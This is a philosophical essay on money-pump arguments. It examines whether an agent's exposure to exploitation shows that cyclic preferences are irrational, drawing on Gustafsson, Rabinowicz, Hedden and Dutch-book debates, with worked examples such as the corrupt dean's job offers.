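# Whether vulnerability to exploitation shows that cyclic preferences are irrational

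## What a cyclic preference is and how a money pump works

A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has cyclic preferences. Whichever of the three they hold, they would rather have one of the others, so if they keep trading for the one they prefer, they end up with the one they started with. Economists in particular have long treated such preferences as irrational. The best-known argument for this view is the money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers still dispute what the argument proves. Some hold that the loss makes cyclic preferences irrational. Others hold that the loss only reveals a fault that would exist even if nobody made the offers, and a few doubt that it shows any fault.

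### Preferences, cycles and transitivity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) follows the usual practice of defining strict preference and indifference in terms of one broader relation, ranking X at least as high as Y. Someone strictly prefers X to Y when they rank X at least as high as Y but do not rank Y at least as high as X. They are indifferent when they rank each at least as high as the other. On these definitions, nobody can strictly prefer X to Y and also Y to X, so the shortest possible cycle of strict preferences has three members.

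Acyclicity requires that strict preferences never form a cycle of any length. Transitivity is the stronger requirement that anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Any cycle of strict preferences violates transitivity. For example, someone who strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, so transitivity requires them to rank A at least as high as C. But strictly preferring C to A means, by definition, not ranking A at least as high as C.

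A person can violate transitivity without having cyclic preferences. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar, the second with one grain, and so on up to 999 grains. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. The drinker's strict preferences do not form a cycle. A trader could still try to profit by offering free swaps from each cup to the next and then charging for a return to the first, but this depends on the drinker agreeing to 999 swaps they do not care about, whereas an agent with cyclic preferences wants to make every swap.

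The agent must also hold all the rankings at the same time. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), who published the first money-pump example in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, noticed that three successive choices might each come from an orderly ranking that the person held only for a moment. They therefore preferred to treat preferences as dispositions that last over a period, with particular choices as evidence for them. If the person had changed their mind about one pair halfway through, the charge of irrationality would have to be reconsidered. Money-pump arguments therefore concern agents whose rankings stay the same from the first offer to the last.

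### How a sensible person comes to have a cycle

Someone who is neither confused nor hasty can have cyclic preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book defending the argument, gives the example of a drinker choosing among cups of coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three. But one lump and three taste different, and the drinker has a sweet tooth, so the drinker prefers three lumps to one.

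A single rule produces all three rankings: go by taste where there is a difference to taste, and otherwise take less sugar. The rule seems reasonable, but two cups can each taste the same as a third and still taste different from each other. The drinker can't taste one extra lump but can taste two, and so prefers the cup with less sugar when the cups differ by one lump and the sweeter cup when they differ by two.

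Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, collects several other ways that preferences can become cyclic. In one, taken from Schumm, a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer can tell very different shades apart but not close ones, and prefers any box that looks better in one colour and no worse in the others. Few rules are less contentious. But to this buyer, the first box beats the second on red alone, the second beats the third on green alone, and the third beats the first on blue alone, so the preferences form a cycle. Rabinowicz also constructs a case with a hundred options and a hundred criteria in which, at each step around the cycle, including the step back to the first option, ninety-nine of the criteria favour the move.

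These cases can't be dismissed quickly, because the person in each can give a decent reason for how they rank every pair. That leaves open whether such reasons can ever justify the set of rankings as a whole.

### The job-offer pump

Davidson and his co-authors thought cyclic preferences could not be rational, and they illustrated this with an example they credit to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Mr. S. can choose one of three academic posts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C because in both cases the extra prestige outweighs the $500 difference in salary. But he prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference outweighs the prestige.

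In Gustafsson's retelling, the candidate already holds contract A. A corrupt dean who knows the candidate's preferences starts offering exchanges for $20 each. The candidate prefers C to A, so pays to switch to C, and then prefers B to C, so pays again to switch to B. The dean then says that contract A is still available.

| Trade | Contract given up | Contract held afterwards | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
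| Start | none | A: full professor, $5,000 | $0 |
| 1 | A | C: assistant professor, $6,000 | $20 |
| 2 | C | B: associate professor, $5,500 | $40 |
| 3 | B | A: full professor, $5,000 | $60 |

The candidate now holds the contract they walked in with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. (In the 1955 version the department head charges $25 a time and begins from the assistant post, which changes nothing in the logic.)

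The candidate never acted against their own ranking. Counting total payments, they preferred C for $20 to A for nothing, then B for $40 to C for $20, then A for $60 to B for $40. Yet they would obviously rather have A for nothing than A for $60. This last comparison gives the story its force, because anyone can see which option is worse without a theory of academic prestige.

The story counts against the candidate's preferences only if the dean is an exploiter in a strict sense, someone who makes the offers, risks nothing, and knows nothing relevant that the candidate does not. The dean risks nothing because each exchange only hands over a contract that the candidate can have anyway. The knowledge condition is needed because, as Rabinowicz observes, people with perfectly good preferences often lose out to others who know more than they do. The dean arguably fails this condition by revealing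 the offers one at a time. A candidate who knew the whole series in advance could decline one of them, though later writers have devised series that exploit even that candidate.

### What a preference is worth

A money pump depends on the assumption that a strict preference is worth some small payment, so it would not work on someone who refused to pay for anything. The reason for the assumption is that if someone prefers A to B, even slightly, there should be something they would give up to have A instead of B.

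Gustafsson states the assumption without mentioning money. For any X that a person strictly prefers to Y, there is a slightly spoiled version of X that the person ranks below X but still above Y. The spoiled version is certain to be worse in one respect the person cares about and is the same in every other respect. A-minus is the spoiled version of option A. In the job story, A-minus could be the full professorship with $20 gone from the candidate's pocket. Someone who does not care about money could give it away without being irrational, so for that person A-minus would have to be worse in some other way, such as a smaller office.

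When A-minus is available, the exploiter needs only one payment. The agent starts with A, and the exploiter offers to swap it for C at no charge, then C for B at no charge, and finally B for A-minus. The agent accepts the last trade because it prefers A-minus to B. It ends up with A-minus, which it ranks below A, though it could have kept A by doing nothing.

The assumption can seem too strong for an agent who cares only about things that come in indivisible units. If the smallest coin is a cent and the agent's preference for A over B is worth less than a cent, there may be no A-minus to offer. Gustafsson proposes charging the agent a small chance of losing the cent instead, for example one in a thousand. The exploiter is then paid only occasionally but still risks nothing. If the agent refused even that, however small the chance, it would be unclear in what sense they preferred A to B.

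Running the pump repeatedly requires a stronger assumption than running it once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the pump with a stamp collector who pays a dealer ten cents per swap, and points out that the collector must find each swap worth some payment regardless of how much has already been paid. One round of the job-offer pump requires only that the candidate's ranking of the posts stay the same after a loss of $60, about one per cent of a year's pay. To drain the candidate's savings, the dean would need the ranking to stay the same through far larger losses, and it might well not, since a candidate on the edge of poverty may start to care more about salary than title. But the argument does not require the candidate to be ruined, because if paying for nothing is a sign of irrationality, one round is enough to show it.

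### Two claims, and two readings of the second

Rabinowicz distinguishes two claims that are conflated in the story of the dean. The first, Exploitability, is that someone can offer an agent with cyclic preferences a series of exchanges, at a price, that return the agent to the starting point with less money. The second, Irrationality, is that this vulnerability shows the preferences to be irrational.

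Exploitability and Irrationality need different support. Exploitability concerns what an agent with certain preferences and a certain way of planning would do when faced with a certain series of offers, so one can settle it by writing out the series and working through the agent's choices. Rabinowicz once denied Exploitability for agents who look ahead, but changed his mind when he found a series in 1997 that works on them too. He still doubted Irrationality. He argues that an attitude has grounds as well as consequences, and that if a person has good grounds for a cyclic preference, the fact that it can cost them money may not be enough to condemn it.

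Gustafsson defends both claims, and his book shows what is needed to get from one to the other. His main premise is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. This is hard to deny about the payment, but the premise leaves open whether the preferences behind the payment are irrational too, because a preference can be expensive without being irrational. A taste for old Burgundy, for example, costs much more than $60. But the wine drinker gets wine for the money, while the candidate, by their own reckoning, gets nothing. So whatever is wrong must lie in paying and getting nothing in return, which can be understood in two ways.

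On the pragmatic reading, cyclic preferences are irrational because an exploiter can use them to cause the agent a loss. People act on their preferences, so it is fair to judge preferences by where acting on them leads, and cyclic preferences can lead someone from A to A-minus with that person's approval at every step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the money pump in roughly this way. The irrationality it identifies is instrumental. The preferences serve the agent's own ends badly, because the agent can finish in a position worse by their own lights than the one they started from. This view gives a reason to avoid cycles even to someone who sees no value in consistency as such, but its verdict begins to resemble conditional advice. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, accepts this consequence. He takes pragmatic arguments to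 support only the conditional recommendation that people who are going to settle each decision separately as it comes up had better keep their preferences free of cycles.

On the symptomatic reading, exploitability only reveals an inconsistency already present in the preferences. The dean just makes the fault visible, and the $60 is incidental. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, calls the vulnerability "indicative, not constitutive" of the defect, although he doubts that anyone has managed to exhibit the defect by itself. (David Lewis took the same view of Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss even though the agent finds each bet acceptable.) Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, moves some way towards this reading by changing the trader's motives. His trader, Mr Whippee, leads a customer called Jones from vanilla ice cream to strawberry to chocolate and back to vanilla,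 and charges a fee for the first swap only. Dougherty suggests imagining him as a kindly old man who only wants people to have the flavour they like and lets them choose how small the fee should be. Jones still ends up with the same ice cream and less money, and her preferences still seem irrational. The example shows that the trader's malice doesn't matter, but because Jones still loses money, it doesn't show that the loss is irrelevant too.

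The two readings give different answers when exploiters are scarce. If cyclic preferences are irrational because they expose a person to harm, then the likelihood of that harm ought to matter, and there seems to be little wrong with the preferences of someone who will never meet a corrupt dean. If the harm is only a symptom of irrationality, the preferences are just as irrational when there is no one to exploit them.

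They also disagree about whether avoiding exploitation answers the objection to cycles. Suppose that exploiters are everywhere but the candidate has become very good at spotting them and turning them away. Someone who objects to cycles because of what they cost should be at least partly satisfied, provided the precautions are cheap. A defender of the symptomatic reading would say that the candidate has avoided losing money but still has inconsistent preferences. Both sides can agree that a candidate who escapes by giving up one of the three preferences, a case Gustafsson mentions, has not defended the cycle, because they no longer have it.

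The hardest test for the symptomatic reading is to describe the fault without mentioning loss. If the only objection to the candidate's preferences is that a dean could take their money, the loss is not a symptom of anything, and only the pragmatic reading is left. Davidson and colleagues proposed such a fault before the department head in their story asks for any money. Whichever of the three jobs Mr. S. accepts, he would rather have another, so he cannot use his preferences to choose. Gustafsson's position is harder to place. He says that the argument targets the structure of the preferences, that the size of the loss does not matter, and that he is not trying to show that cycles are likely to harm anyone, all of which sounds symptomatic. Yet his central premise is about paying for what one could have had for nothing, and without some payment he would have no pump.

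## The person who never meets an exploiter

A second candidate ranks the three academic posts as the first one did, but her dean is honest. She signs one contract, keeps the job until she retires, and is never offered a swap, so the preferences that cost the first candidate $60 cost her nothing.

On the symptomatic reading, someone with cyclic preferences is equally irrational whether or not they ever meet an exploiter. A defender of the pragmatic reading has to explain what is wrong with someone who has these preferences but never suffers the loss.

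### How likely the fatal offers are

The same problem comes up for people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, since a bookie could offer such people bets that guarantee them a loss. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, reports the critics' complaint that there are no clever bookies who know what he believes and can compel him to bet. (David Lewis joked about how few "sneaky Dutchmen" there are.)

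The complaint is at least as strong when it concerns preferences. To exploit the second candidate, someone would have to know that her preferences are cyclic, control all three posts, and find the scheme worth the trouble. The LessWrong forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* points out that the options must also be tradable for one another, and that earlier trades must not change what the person wants next. Job contracts and cups of coffee can meet these conditions. But someone might also have cyclic preferences among three countries to have grown up in, which nobody can trade.

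Actual money pumps seem hard to find. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a forum discussion, was started by someone who had looked for one on and off for months without success. Others suggested casinos, and people who take out an expensive loan against their salary every month for decades. One participant described an acquaintance who would buy a games console, realise he couldn't pay the rent, sell the console cheaply, and do much the same a few months later. None of these is clearly a money pump. The gambler may be paying for the excitement, the borrower may want the money sooner, and the man with the consoles may be bad at budgeting.

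A failed search by forum members is weak evidence that money pumps are rare. The person who asked also wondered whether they might be common but hard to recognise, because the victims lose time, affection or status rather than money. Another participant suggested that any pump would be short-lived because people who are exploited change their behaviour.

Gustafsson attributes a subtler version of the objection to Pettigrew's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020), a book about the betting version of the argument. The subtler objection is that the agent may think it unlikely that they will ever face such a series of offers. This is harder to answer than a claim about how many exploiters there are, because what it is rational for people to do seems to depend on what they believe. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) gives the example of a guest who falsely believes that the hotel is on fire,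 and for whom it may be rational to jump into the canal despite having no reason to.

The same distinction applies even if the second candidate is wrong about her dean. Suppose she has good evidence that deans are honest, and revising her preferences would take some effort. If a corrupt dean then takes $60 from her, she has been unlucky, but it doesn't follow that she was irrational to leave her preferences alone. So the objection at its strongest requires only that a person can reasonably believe exploiters are rare, even if they are not.

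### What it would cost to do something about it

A defender of the pragmatic reading can respond with either of two views of why the loss matters. On the likely-loss version, cyclic preferences are irrational because they will probably lead to a loss for the agent. On the possible-case version, they are irrational because in some possible situation, however unlikely, they would force the agent to do something irrational.

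The likely-cost version can be checked with a calculation, in which all the figures except the $60 loss and the $5,000 salary are invented. Suppose the second candidate thinks she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a corrupt dean who leads her round the cycle once. Her expected loss is then $60 divided by 1,000, or six cents. Suppose also that she could straighten out her preferences with two hours of thought. At $5,000 for a year of about 2,000 working hours, her time is worth $2.50 an hour, so the revision would take $5 worth of her time.

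| Chance of meeting the dean | Expected loss if she does nothing | Cost of revising now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.06 | $5 |
| 1 in 100 | $0.60 | $5 |
| 1 in 12 | $5 | $5 |
| 1 in 2 | $30 | $5 |

On these numbers, revising now is worth the cost only if the chance of meeting the dean is above one in twelve. It is cheaper to wait and revise only if someone exploits her. At one chance in a thousand, waiting has an expected cost of six and a half cents, which is a thousandth of the combined $60 loss and $5 of thought that would follow it.

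Two hours is probably an underestimate too, because it assumes she already knows where the cycle is. Someone with strict preferences among a hundred options would have to check nearly all 4,950 pairs to be sure there was no cycle. At a minute per pair, that is about 82 hours, or a little over $200 of the candidate's time.

A larger loss would change the result. If the dean could take $5,000 from the candidate, a one-in-a-thousand chance of that happening would justify spending $5 on the revision. Gustafsson describes a series of offers that leads the victim to pay more than $1,000,000, provided that adding the same small sum to every option doesn't change the victim's preferences. But the candidate doesn't have a million dollars, and a dean who could run such a scheme on her is presumably even less likely than one who wants $60.

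So on the likely-cost version, the second candidate can reasonably leave her preferences as they are. Someone who holds this version could accept that result, but would have to give up the general claim that cyclic preferences are irrational, because whether a particular cycle was irrational would depend on how many exploiters were nearby and how long the person took to think.

The calculation also leaves out any benefits. According to Gustafsson, Parfit objected in 2011 that cyclic preferences may have good effects as well as bad ones. It is easy to make up a case. If an eccentric donor gave $100 to anyone with cyclic preferences, and candidates were as likely to meet the donor as the corrupt dean, then on average having a cycle would be profitable. A more ordinary case might be someone who always prefers walking to reading, gardening to walking, and reading to gardening. Such a person keeps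 moving from one activity to the next, and may live better than someone who settled on one of them for good. (One could reply that this person just wants variety and has no real cycle.)

The donor's $100 gives people a reason to want cyclic preferences, but it doesn't seem to make those preferences any more sensible. The same doubt applies to the dean's $60. In *The Impotence of the Value Pump*, Halstead (2015) argues that losing out in a money pump gives no reason at all to believe that someone is irrational. If costs and benefits have nothing to do with whether a preference is rational, the likely-cost version fails even where exploiters are common.

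### Why a merely possible pump might be enough

Gustafsson defends the possible-case version. He defines a money-pump argument as one showing that people who violate some requirement, but are otherwise rational, would in some possible situation pay for something they could have kept for free. He says the argument is not meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful.

To get from that possible situation to the second candidate, he relies on what he calls the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. According to this principle, if there is a possible situation in which a combination of preferences forces anyone who has it to violate a requirement of rationality, then that combination is irrational in every possible situation.

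The victim violates the requirement not to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. Gustafsson limits this requirement to people who know what offers are coming, prefer A to A-minus, and can keep A by walking away from every offer, where there is only one way to walk away from them all. It is irrational for such a person to follow a plan that ends with A-minus.

The case against the second candidate then takes three steps:

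1. There is a possible series of offers, all known to her in advance, in which choosing rationally by her own preferences would take her from A to A-minus.
2. In that situation she would violate the requirement, and her preferences would have forced her to do so.
3. By the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, those preferences are therefore irrational everywhere, including in the office of an honest dean.

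None of these steps depends on the probability of meeting an exploiter, so it makes no difference whether exploiters are rare or whether she believes they are. Gustafsson presents this as his answer to Pettigrew. He says it also answers the objections from Parfit and Halstead, since both concern the practical results of having cyclic preferences.

The eccentric donor example shows why good effects don't undermine this version of the argument. Suppose there is also a tyrant who fines everyone with acyclic preferences $60. These people would be poorer, but they would not have chosen irrationally, because they had no offer to refuse. The first candidate, by contrast, could have kept the contract for nothing and paid anyway. So one can't discredit acyclic preferences just by imagining a world in which people lose money for having them.

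### Whether rationality can depend on luck

The idea behind the principle, in Gustafsson's words, is that "there's no rational luck". Whether people are rational shouldn't depend on the situation they happen to be in. The two candidates make this plausible because they have the same preferences and reason equally well, and differ only in who runs their university. It would be strange if the second candidate became irrational when a corrupt dean replaced her honest one, even though she hadn't heard about the change.

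Gustafsson compares this with the older debate about moral luck. Two people drive home drunk, and one of them hits a pedestrian. Many people think the drivers are equally to blame, since only luck made the difference. But many others think the one who hit the pedestrian is more to blame, so the comparison will persuade only those who already think luck makes no difference to blame.

The way we discover that a person is exploitable offers better support. Christensen says that if we can work out how to inflict a sure loss on someone who accepts certain betting odds, without knowing anything about the world, then something is wrong with the odds and with the beliefs behind them. Because we can find the fault without knowing anything about the world, it must lie within the beliefs rather than in how well they fit the world. The same seems true of the candidates, since anyone who knows their three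 rankings can write out a series of offers that guarantees a loss without asking whether any dean is honest.

In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, Schwarz (2018) uses an imagined double to argue that the mere possibility of a sure loss matters. Anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability could have a double with the same degrees of belief who cares only about money and is offered the bets that produce the sure loss. The double is certain to lose money while trying to make as much as possible. Schwarz concludes that the fault must lie in the double's beliefs, which the original person shares.

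The first candidate can serve as the second candidate's double. They have the same preferences, but their beliefs differ. Gustafsson requires the victim to know which offers are coming, so a first candidate who meets this condition believes that a series of offers lies ahead, while the second candidate does not. One could accept that two people with exactly the same attitudes must be equally rational, and still say that only the first candidate is irrational. The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability is therefore stronger than the thought that luck makes no difference.

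A defender of the principle could answer that the first candidate's extra belief is true and well supported, so the fault must lie in the preferences. But two attitudes can each be reasonable without being reasonable together. It may be sensible to plan a walk across a frozen lake and irrational to keep the plan after learning that the ice is thin, but nobody would conclude that the plan had been irrational all along. Someone who ties rationality to a person's actual circumstances can say the same about cyclic preferences. On this view, they are reasonable until the person learns that an exploiter is coming, at which point the person must give one of them up.

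I think the best reply is that preferences among complete outcomes are unlike plans. The thickness of the ice affects whether crossing the lake is a good idea, but news about a corrupt dean doesn't affect whether a full professorship at $5,000 is better than an assistant professorship at $6,000.

Gustafsson defines each outcome to include everything the agent cares about, so the candidate learns nothing new about the posts themselves from the news. If she had good grounds for her three preferences before she heard it, she has the same grounds afterwards.

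The critic can grant this and say that she should give up a preference because keeping it now has bad consequences. That is the same kind of reason as the donor's $100, so the two sides again disagree about whether the consequences of having a preference bear on its rationality. Those who think that only the fit among a person's attitudes matters will find the principle natural, but they are already close to the symptomatic reading. Those who started from the harm that cycles do still have little reason to accept the principle.

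The betting version of the argument faces a similar tension. In *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, Pettigrew (2018) sets out an argument that degrees of belief are irrational if they require a series of decisions that is sure to leave a person worse off than another available series. It is enough that the person might face those decisions. Yet the argument starts from the idea that degrees of belief exist to guide action, and are better or worse depending on how the resulting decisions turn out. By that standard, it is natural to give more weight to decisions a person will probably face than to ones they almost certainly won't.

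Rabinowicz offers the critic a more modest position by treating the money pump only as advice to people who make each decision separately. They could avoid the loss by choosing a whole course of action at once, but he points out that this is often inconvenient and that people may lack the self-control to follow through. Someone who cares about actual circumstances could add that the advice applies only to people with some real prospect of meeting an exploiter's offers. It would then not apply to the second candidate, even if she decides things one at a time.

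The principle also needs careful handling because a single possible case is enough to condemn a set of preferences. If a demon drugged everyone who prefers tea to coffee so that they made foolish choices, their preference would in one sense force them to be irrational, but there is obviously nothing wrong with preferring tea. A defender of the principle would have to say that preferences force a mistake only when the mistake results from choosing rationally given those preferences.

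The requirement that people would violate if they met an exploiter must also have no exceptions. Gustafsson considers a simpler rule, that ending up with A-minus when one could have had A is always a sign of irrationality. He rejects it because people with clearly rational preferences would break it in some cases with an infinite series of trades. This is one reason his own requirement mentions an exploiter whose offers the agent could have walked away from.

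### When nobody could run the pump

The pump may be unlikely, but it has to be possible, because the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability applies only to possible situations. Gustafsson acknowledges that its possibility is a substantial assumption. Some preferences concern options that could never appear together in one choice, and no exploiter could use those preferences.

Suppose a lecturer can stay in her present job, move to a quiet college, or take a demanding post abroad. She prefers staying to moving to the quiet college, and prefers the quiet college to the post abroad. But if the post abroad were the only alternative to staying, she would take it, because turning it down would be timid. These preferences need not form a cycle, because staying when the only alternative is the quiet college is a different option from staying when the only alternative is the post abroad.

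Now suppose she also prefers going abroad to staying-when-the-only-alternative-is-the-quiet-college. This does complete a cycle, but no choice could ever test the new preference. As soon as someone offers her the post abroad, the quiet college is no longer the only alternative to staying. An exploiter could not make the offer that the pump requires, and this has nothing to do with the supply of exploiters. (Gustafsson uses a case of Broome's with the same structure, about a choice between staying at home, visiting Rome and going mountaineering.)

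Gustafsson's solution is to treat two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. The lecturer may reasonably care about whether she is being timid, and the alternatives matter only because they affect that. So staying when the only alternative is the quiet college is the same outcome as staying without being timid. She could face a choice between that outcome and going abroad if, for instance, a doctor had advised her against the climate, so that staying would not be timid. The pump is then possible after all. But this works only if it is irrational to care about the alternatives for their own sake, and someone who thinks otherwise will still have a cycle that no one can exploit.

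A second example comes from population ethics. Compare three possible populations:

- **A** is a large number of people with very good lives.
- **A-plus** is the same people with the same lives, together with a great many others whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Z** is the same people as in A-plus, all with lives barely worth living, but slightly better than the worst lives in A-plus and with more well-being in total.

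Many people prefer A to Z, Z to A-plus, and A-plus to A, which is a cycle. No trader can swap one population for another, but Gustafsson's argument needs only a possible case of exploitation. He considers the view that a person could not have come into existence through any causal history other than their actual one. If that view is right, even a possible case is ruled out, because a money pump for this cycle would need several different histories that lead to the same additional people.

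Gustafsson rejects the view by comparing birth with death. Hardly anyone believes that there is only one way a given person could die. He argues that what is essential to a person should not depend on the direction of time, so there should not be only one way a person could have come into existence either. This may well be right, but it is far removed from the example of the corrupt dean. If the irrationality of a preference consists in what an exploiter could do with it, then whether this cycle is irrational depends on the metaphysics of birth. An impossible pump is easier to accept on the symptomatic reading, because it would only mean that one way of revealing the fault was unavailable.

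### Offers that come from one's own thoughts

Another reply to the absent-bookie objection, found in online discussions of money pumps, does not require an exploiter. It starts from the idea that people use their preferences while deciding. On this view, being "offered" an option may mean only that the person has thought of it.

Suppose the second candidate has all three contracts on her desk and is inclined to sign A. Then she thinks of C and prefers it to A. Next she thinks of B and prefers it to C, and then she thinks of A again and prefers it to B. If she always moves to whichever option she prefers to her current one, she will never sign anything. Nobody has taken her money, but she is losing time. If she treated the three posts as equally good, she could stop comparing them and look for a fourth that was better than all three.

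The reply has two advantages. Everyone has to deliberate, so it applies even to a person who never meets an exploiter. It also covers options that no one could trade, since a person can compare three countries they might have grown up in just by thinking about them.

But it again identifies a cost, and the cost can be small. Suppose the candidate spends a minute cycling through the contracts before she notices and picks one at random. At $2.50 an hour, that minute is worth about four cents, so it would take about 120 such minutes to justify the $5 cost of revising her preferences. A coffee drinker who did the same every morning would reach that total in four months, but the candidate chooses a job only once.

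She can also escape the loop without giving up her preferences. She could decide in advance to stop after one round and take whichever contract she then holds, while still preferring each post to the next. Treating the three posts as equal would also get her out, but it might misdescribe what she wants, since she cares about the extra $1,000. And someone who only considers two of the options at a time will never enter the loop, just as someone with an honest dean will never pay the $60.

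## Reasonable people who can also be made to lose

The candidate with the honest dean has cyclic preferences and loses nothing. Someone can also lead people into a certain loss when they have no cyclic preferences and nothing else is obviously wrong with them. If so, a certain loss is not enough to show that a person is irrational, and anyone who defends the money-pump argument has to explain how the first candidate's $60 loss differs from theirs.

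### An exploiter who knows more

Suppose a woman pays $50 for a place on tomorrow's boat trip, with a $40 refund if the skipper cancels. The skipper has already seen a storm warning that she has no way of knowing about, and he is certain to cancel. When he does, she is back where she started, without a trip, but $10 poorer.

Like the dean, the skipper took no risk and left his passenger with a slightly worse version of what she started with. But she made no mistake. As far as she knew, a storm was unlikely, and the trip was worth $50 and a small chance of losing $10. If she had known what the skipper knew, she would have kept her money.

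Gustafsson excludes such cases by requiring the victim to know which offers are coming. He also mentions Briggs's suggestion that what matters is whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects, rather than what the exploiter knows. For example, a faulty ticket machine that works only in the damp air before a storm will sell tickets only for trips that the skipper later cancels. Its owner may know no more about the weather than the customers do, but every customer loses $10. The customers are no more irrational than the passenger, because they had no reason to expect the machine to work like that. Gustafsson's condition also excludes this case, since the customers don't know the whole set-up.

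### A couple with one bank account

A bookie can also make a guaranteed profit from two people who disagree, as Christensen pointed out in 1991. In an illustrative case, a married couple share a bank account. The wife is 70 per cent confident that the local team will win tomorrow's match, which can't end in a draw, and the husband is 40 per cent confident. The bookie sells the wife a $65 bet that pays $100 if the team wins, and the husband a $55 bet that pays $100 if it loses. The couple pay $120 and get $100 back whatever happens.

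| Bets taken | Change in the account the wife expects | Change in the account the husband expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 |
| Only the wife's | +$5 | −$25 |
| Only the husband's | −$25 | +$5 |
| Both | −$20 for certain | −$20 for certain |

The wife pays $65 for a bet she thinks is worth $70, and the husband pays $55 for one he thinks is worth $60, so neither has misjudged a bet. They may have good grounds for disagreeing, for instance if she has watched the team train and he has studied its past results. One person who was 70 per cent confident of a win and 60 per cent confident of a loss would be breaking the laws of probability, but two people can hold these opinions separately without inconsistency. The bookie still makes $20.

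A defender of money pumps can exclude the couple because neither of them could have turned down both bets. Each could refuse only their own bet, so neither could keep the account intact alone. They could have avoided the loss by agreeing to consult each other before betting. If they knew about the bookie and didn't bother, they were careless with their money, but that is no criticism of either one's confidence in the team.

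Christensen was really interested in a betting argument about one person over time. According to that argument, what people believe today should fit with what they expect to believe later, because otherwise a bookie can guarantee a profit by betting with them now and again later. But the same bets produce the same loss if we replace the later self with a spouse. The spouses' disagreement isn't irrational, so the loss alone can't show that disagreement between a person's earlier and later beliefs is irrational.

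### One person as a series of selves

Money pumps seem open to the same objection, since the candidate who pays the dean also acts at several times. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, compares a person's successive selves to players in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer the outcome where neither defects to the one where both do. The couple are in this position because each expects their own bet to make the account $5 better off whatever the other does, but both would prefer no bets to two.

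People don't usually conclude that players who both defect are irrational as a group, or that either of them has irrational preferences. Hedden thinks we should say the same about the successive selves of one person. He gives several examples in which someone predictably loses by doing what they prefer at each moment:

- **The nobleman**, whom Hedden takes from Parfit, is a left-wing twenty-year-old who knows he will be right-wing by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at sixty. He can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at sixty he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. The two gifts would cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither than both. But the young man prefers to sign whatever his older self does, and the older man prefers to give whatever his younger self did, so together they give away $100,000 for nothing.
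- **The patient** wants pain to be in the past and dislikes uncertainty about future pain. Depending on a coin toss she hasn't seen, she will have either four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one on Thursday, or none on Tuesday and three hours on Thursday. A drug will make her forget on Wednesday whether Tuesday's operation happened. A pill on Monday would shorten Thursday's operation by 29 minutes in the first case and lengthen it by 31 in the second. A pill on Wednesday would lengthen it by 30 minutes in the first case and shorten it by 30 in the second. Each pill narrows the range of pain that still lies ahead when she takes it, so she takes both, and whichever way the coin landed she has one more minute of pain.
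- **The pie buyer** prefers apple to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple, and has one pie of each kind. She can swap cherry for blueberry, then blueberry for apple, then apple for cherry, at ten cents a swap. Each offer comes whether or not she accepted the others. She accepts all three and has the same pies and 30 cents less.

Only the pie buyer has cyclic preferences. Wanting pain to be over is very common, and changing one's politics is hardly irrational. Hedden concludes that a predictable loss can be a sign of irrationality but can also occur without it.

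He also tries to explain why such losses look like proof of irrationality. The pie buyer apparently ought to accept each swap, since she prefers what it gives her, but ought not to accept all three. She can't meet all these demands. A rational person would never have to do something she ought not to do, so it seems the buyer's preferences must be irrational.

Hedden denies that she ought not to accept all three swaps. In his view, what someone rationally ought to do must be something they are able to do, and believe they are able to do, at the time. A hiker who could wade across a flooded creek but doubts it is not irrational to look for another crossing. According to Hedden, only present decisions meet this standard, so "ought" and "ought not" never apply to a whole series of actions. If the pie buyer believes that she would stick to a decision to refuse all three swaps, she ought to make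 that decision. But if she expects to decide afresh each time whatever she resolves now, each acceptance may be rational, even though together they cost her 30 cents.

Gustafsson replies that a prisoner's dilemma depends on the players having different preferences, since players who wanted the same things would have no reason to work against each other. In the money pumps he defends, the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, and each later self knows exactly what the earlier ones did. We would expect such selves to be able to avoid a loss that none of them wants. This argument applies to the pie buyer, but not to the nobleman and the patient, whose preferences change between choices.

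The pies also show why shared preferences matter. Suppose that three people, one for each swap, ranked the possible results in the same way. Each would prefer to accept their own swap, whatever the other two did. So they would all prefer the first swap to none, the first two to the first alone, and all three to the first two. But they would also prefer no swaps to three, since three swaps leave them with the same pies and 30 cents less. These preferences form a cycle. People who share a ranking can therefore get into this kind of dilemma only if that ranking is cyclic, whereas no single ranking leads the couple or the nobleman into theirs.

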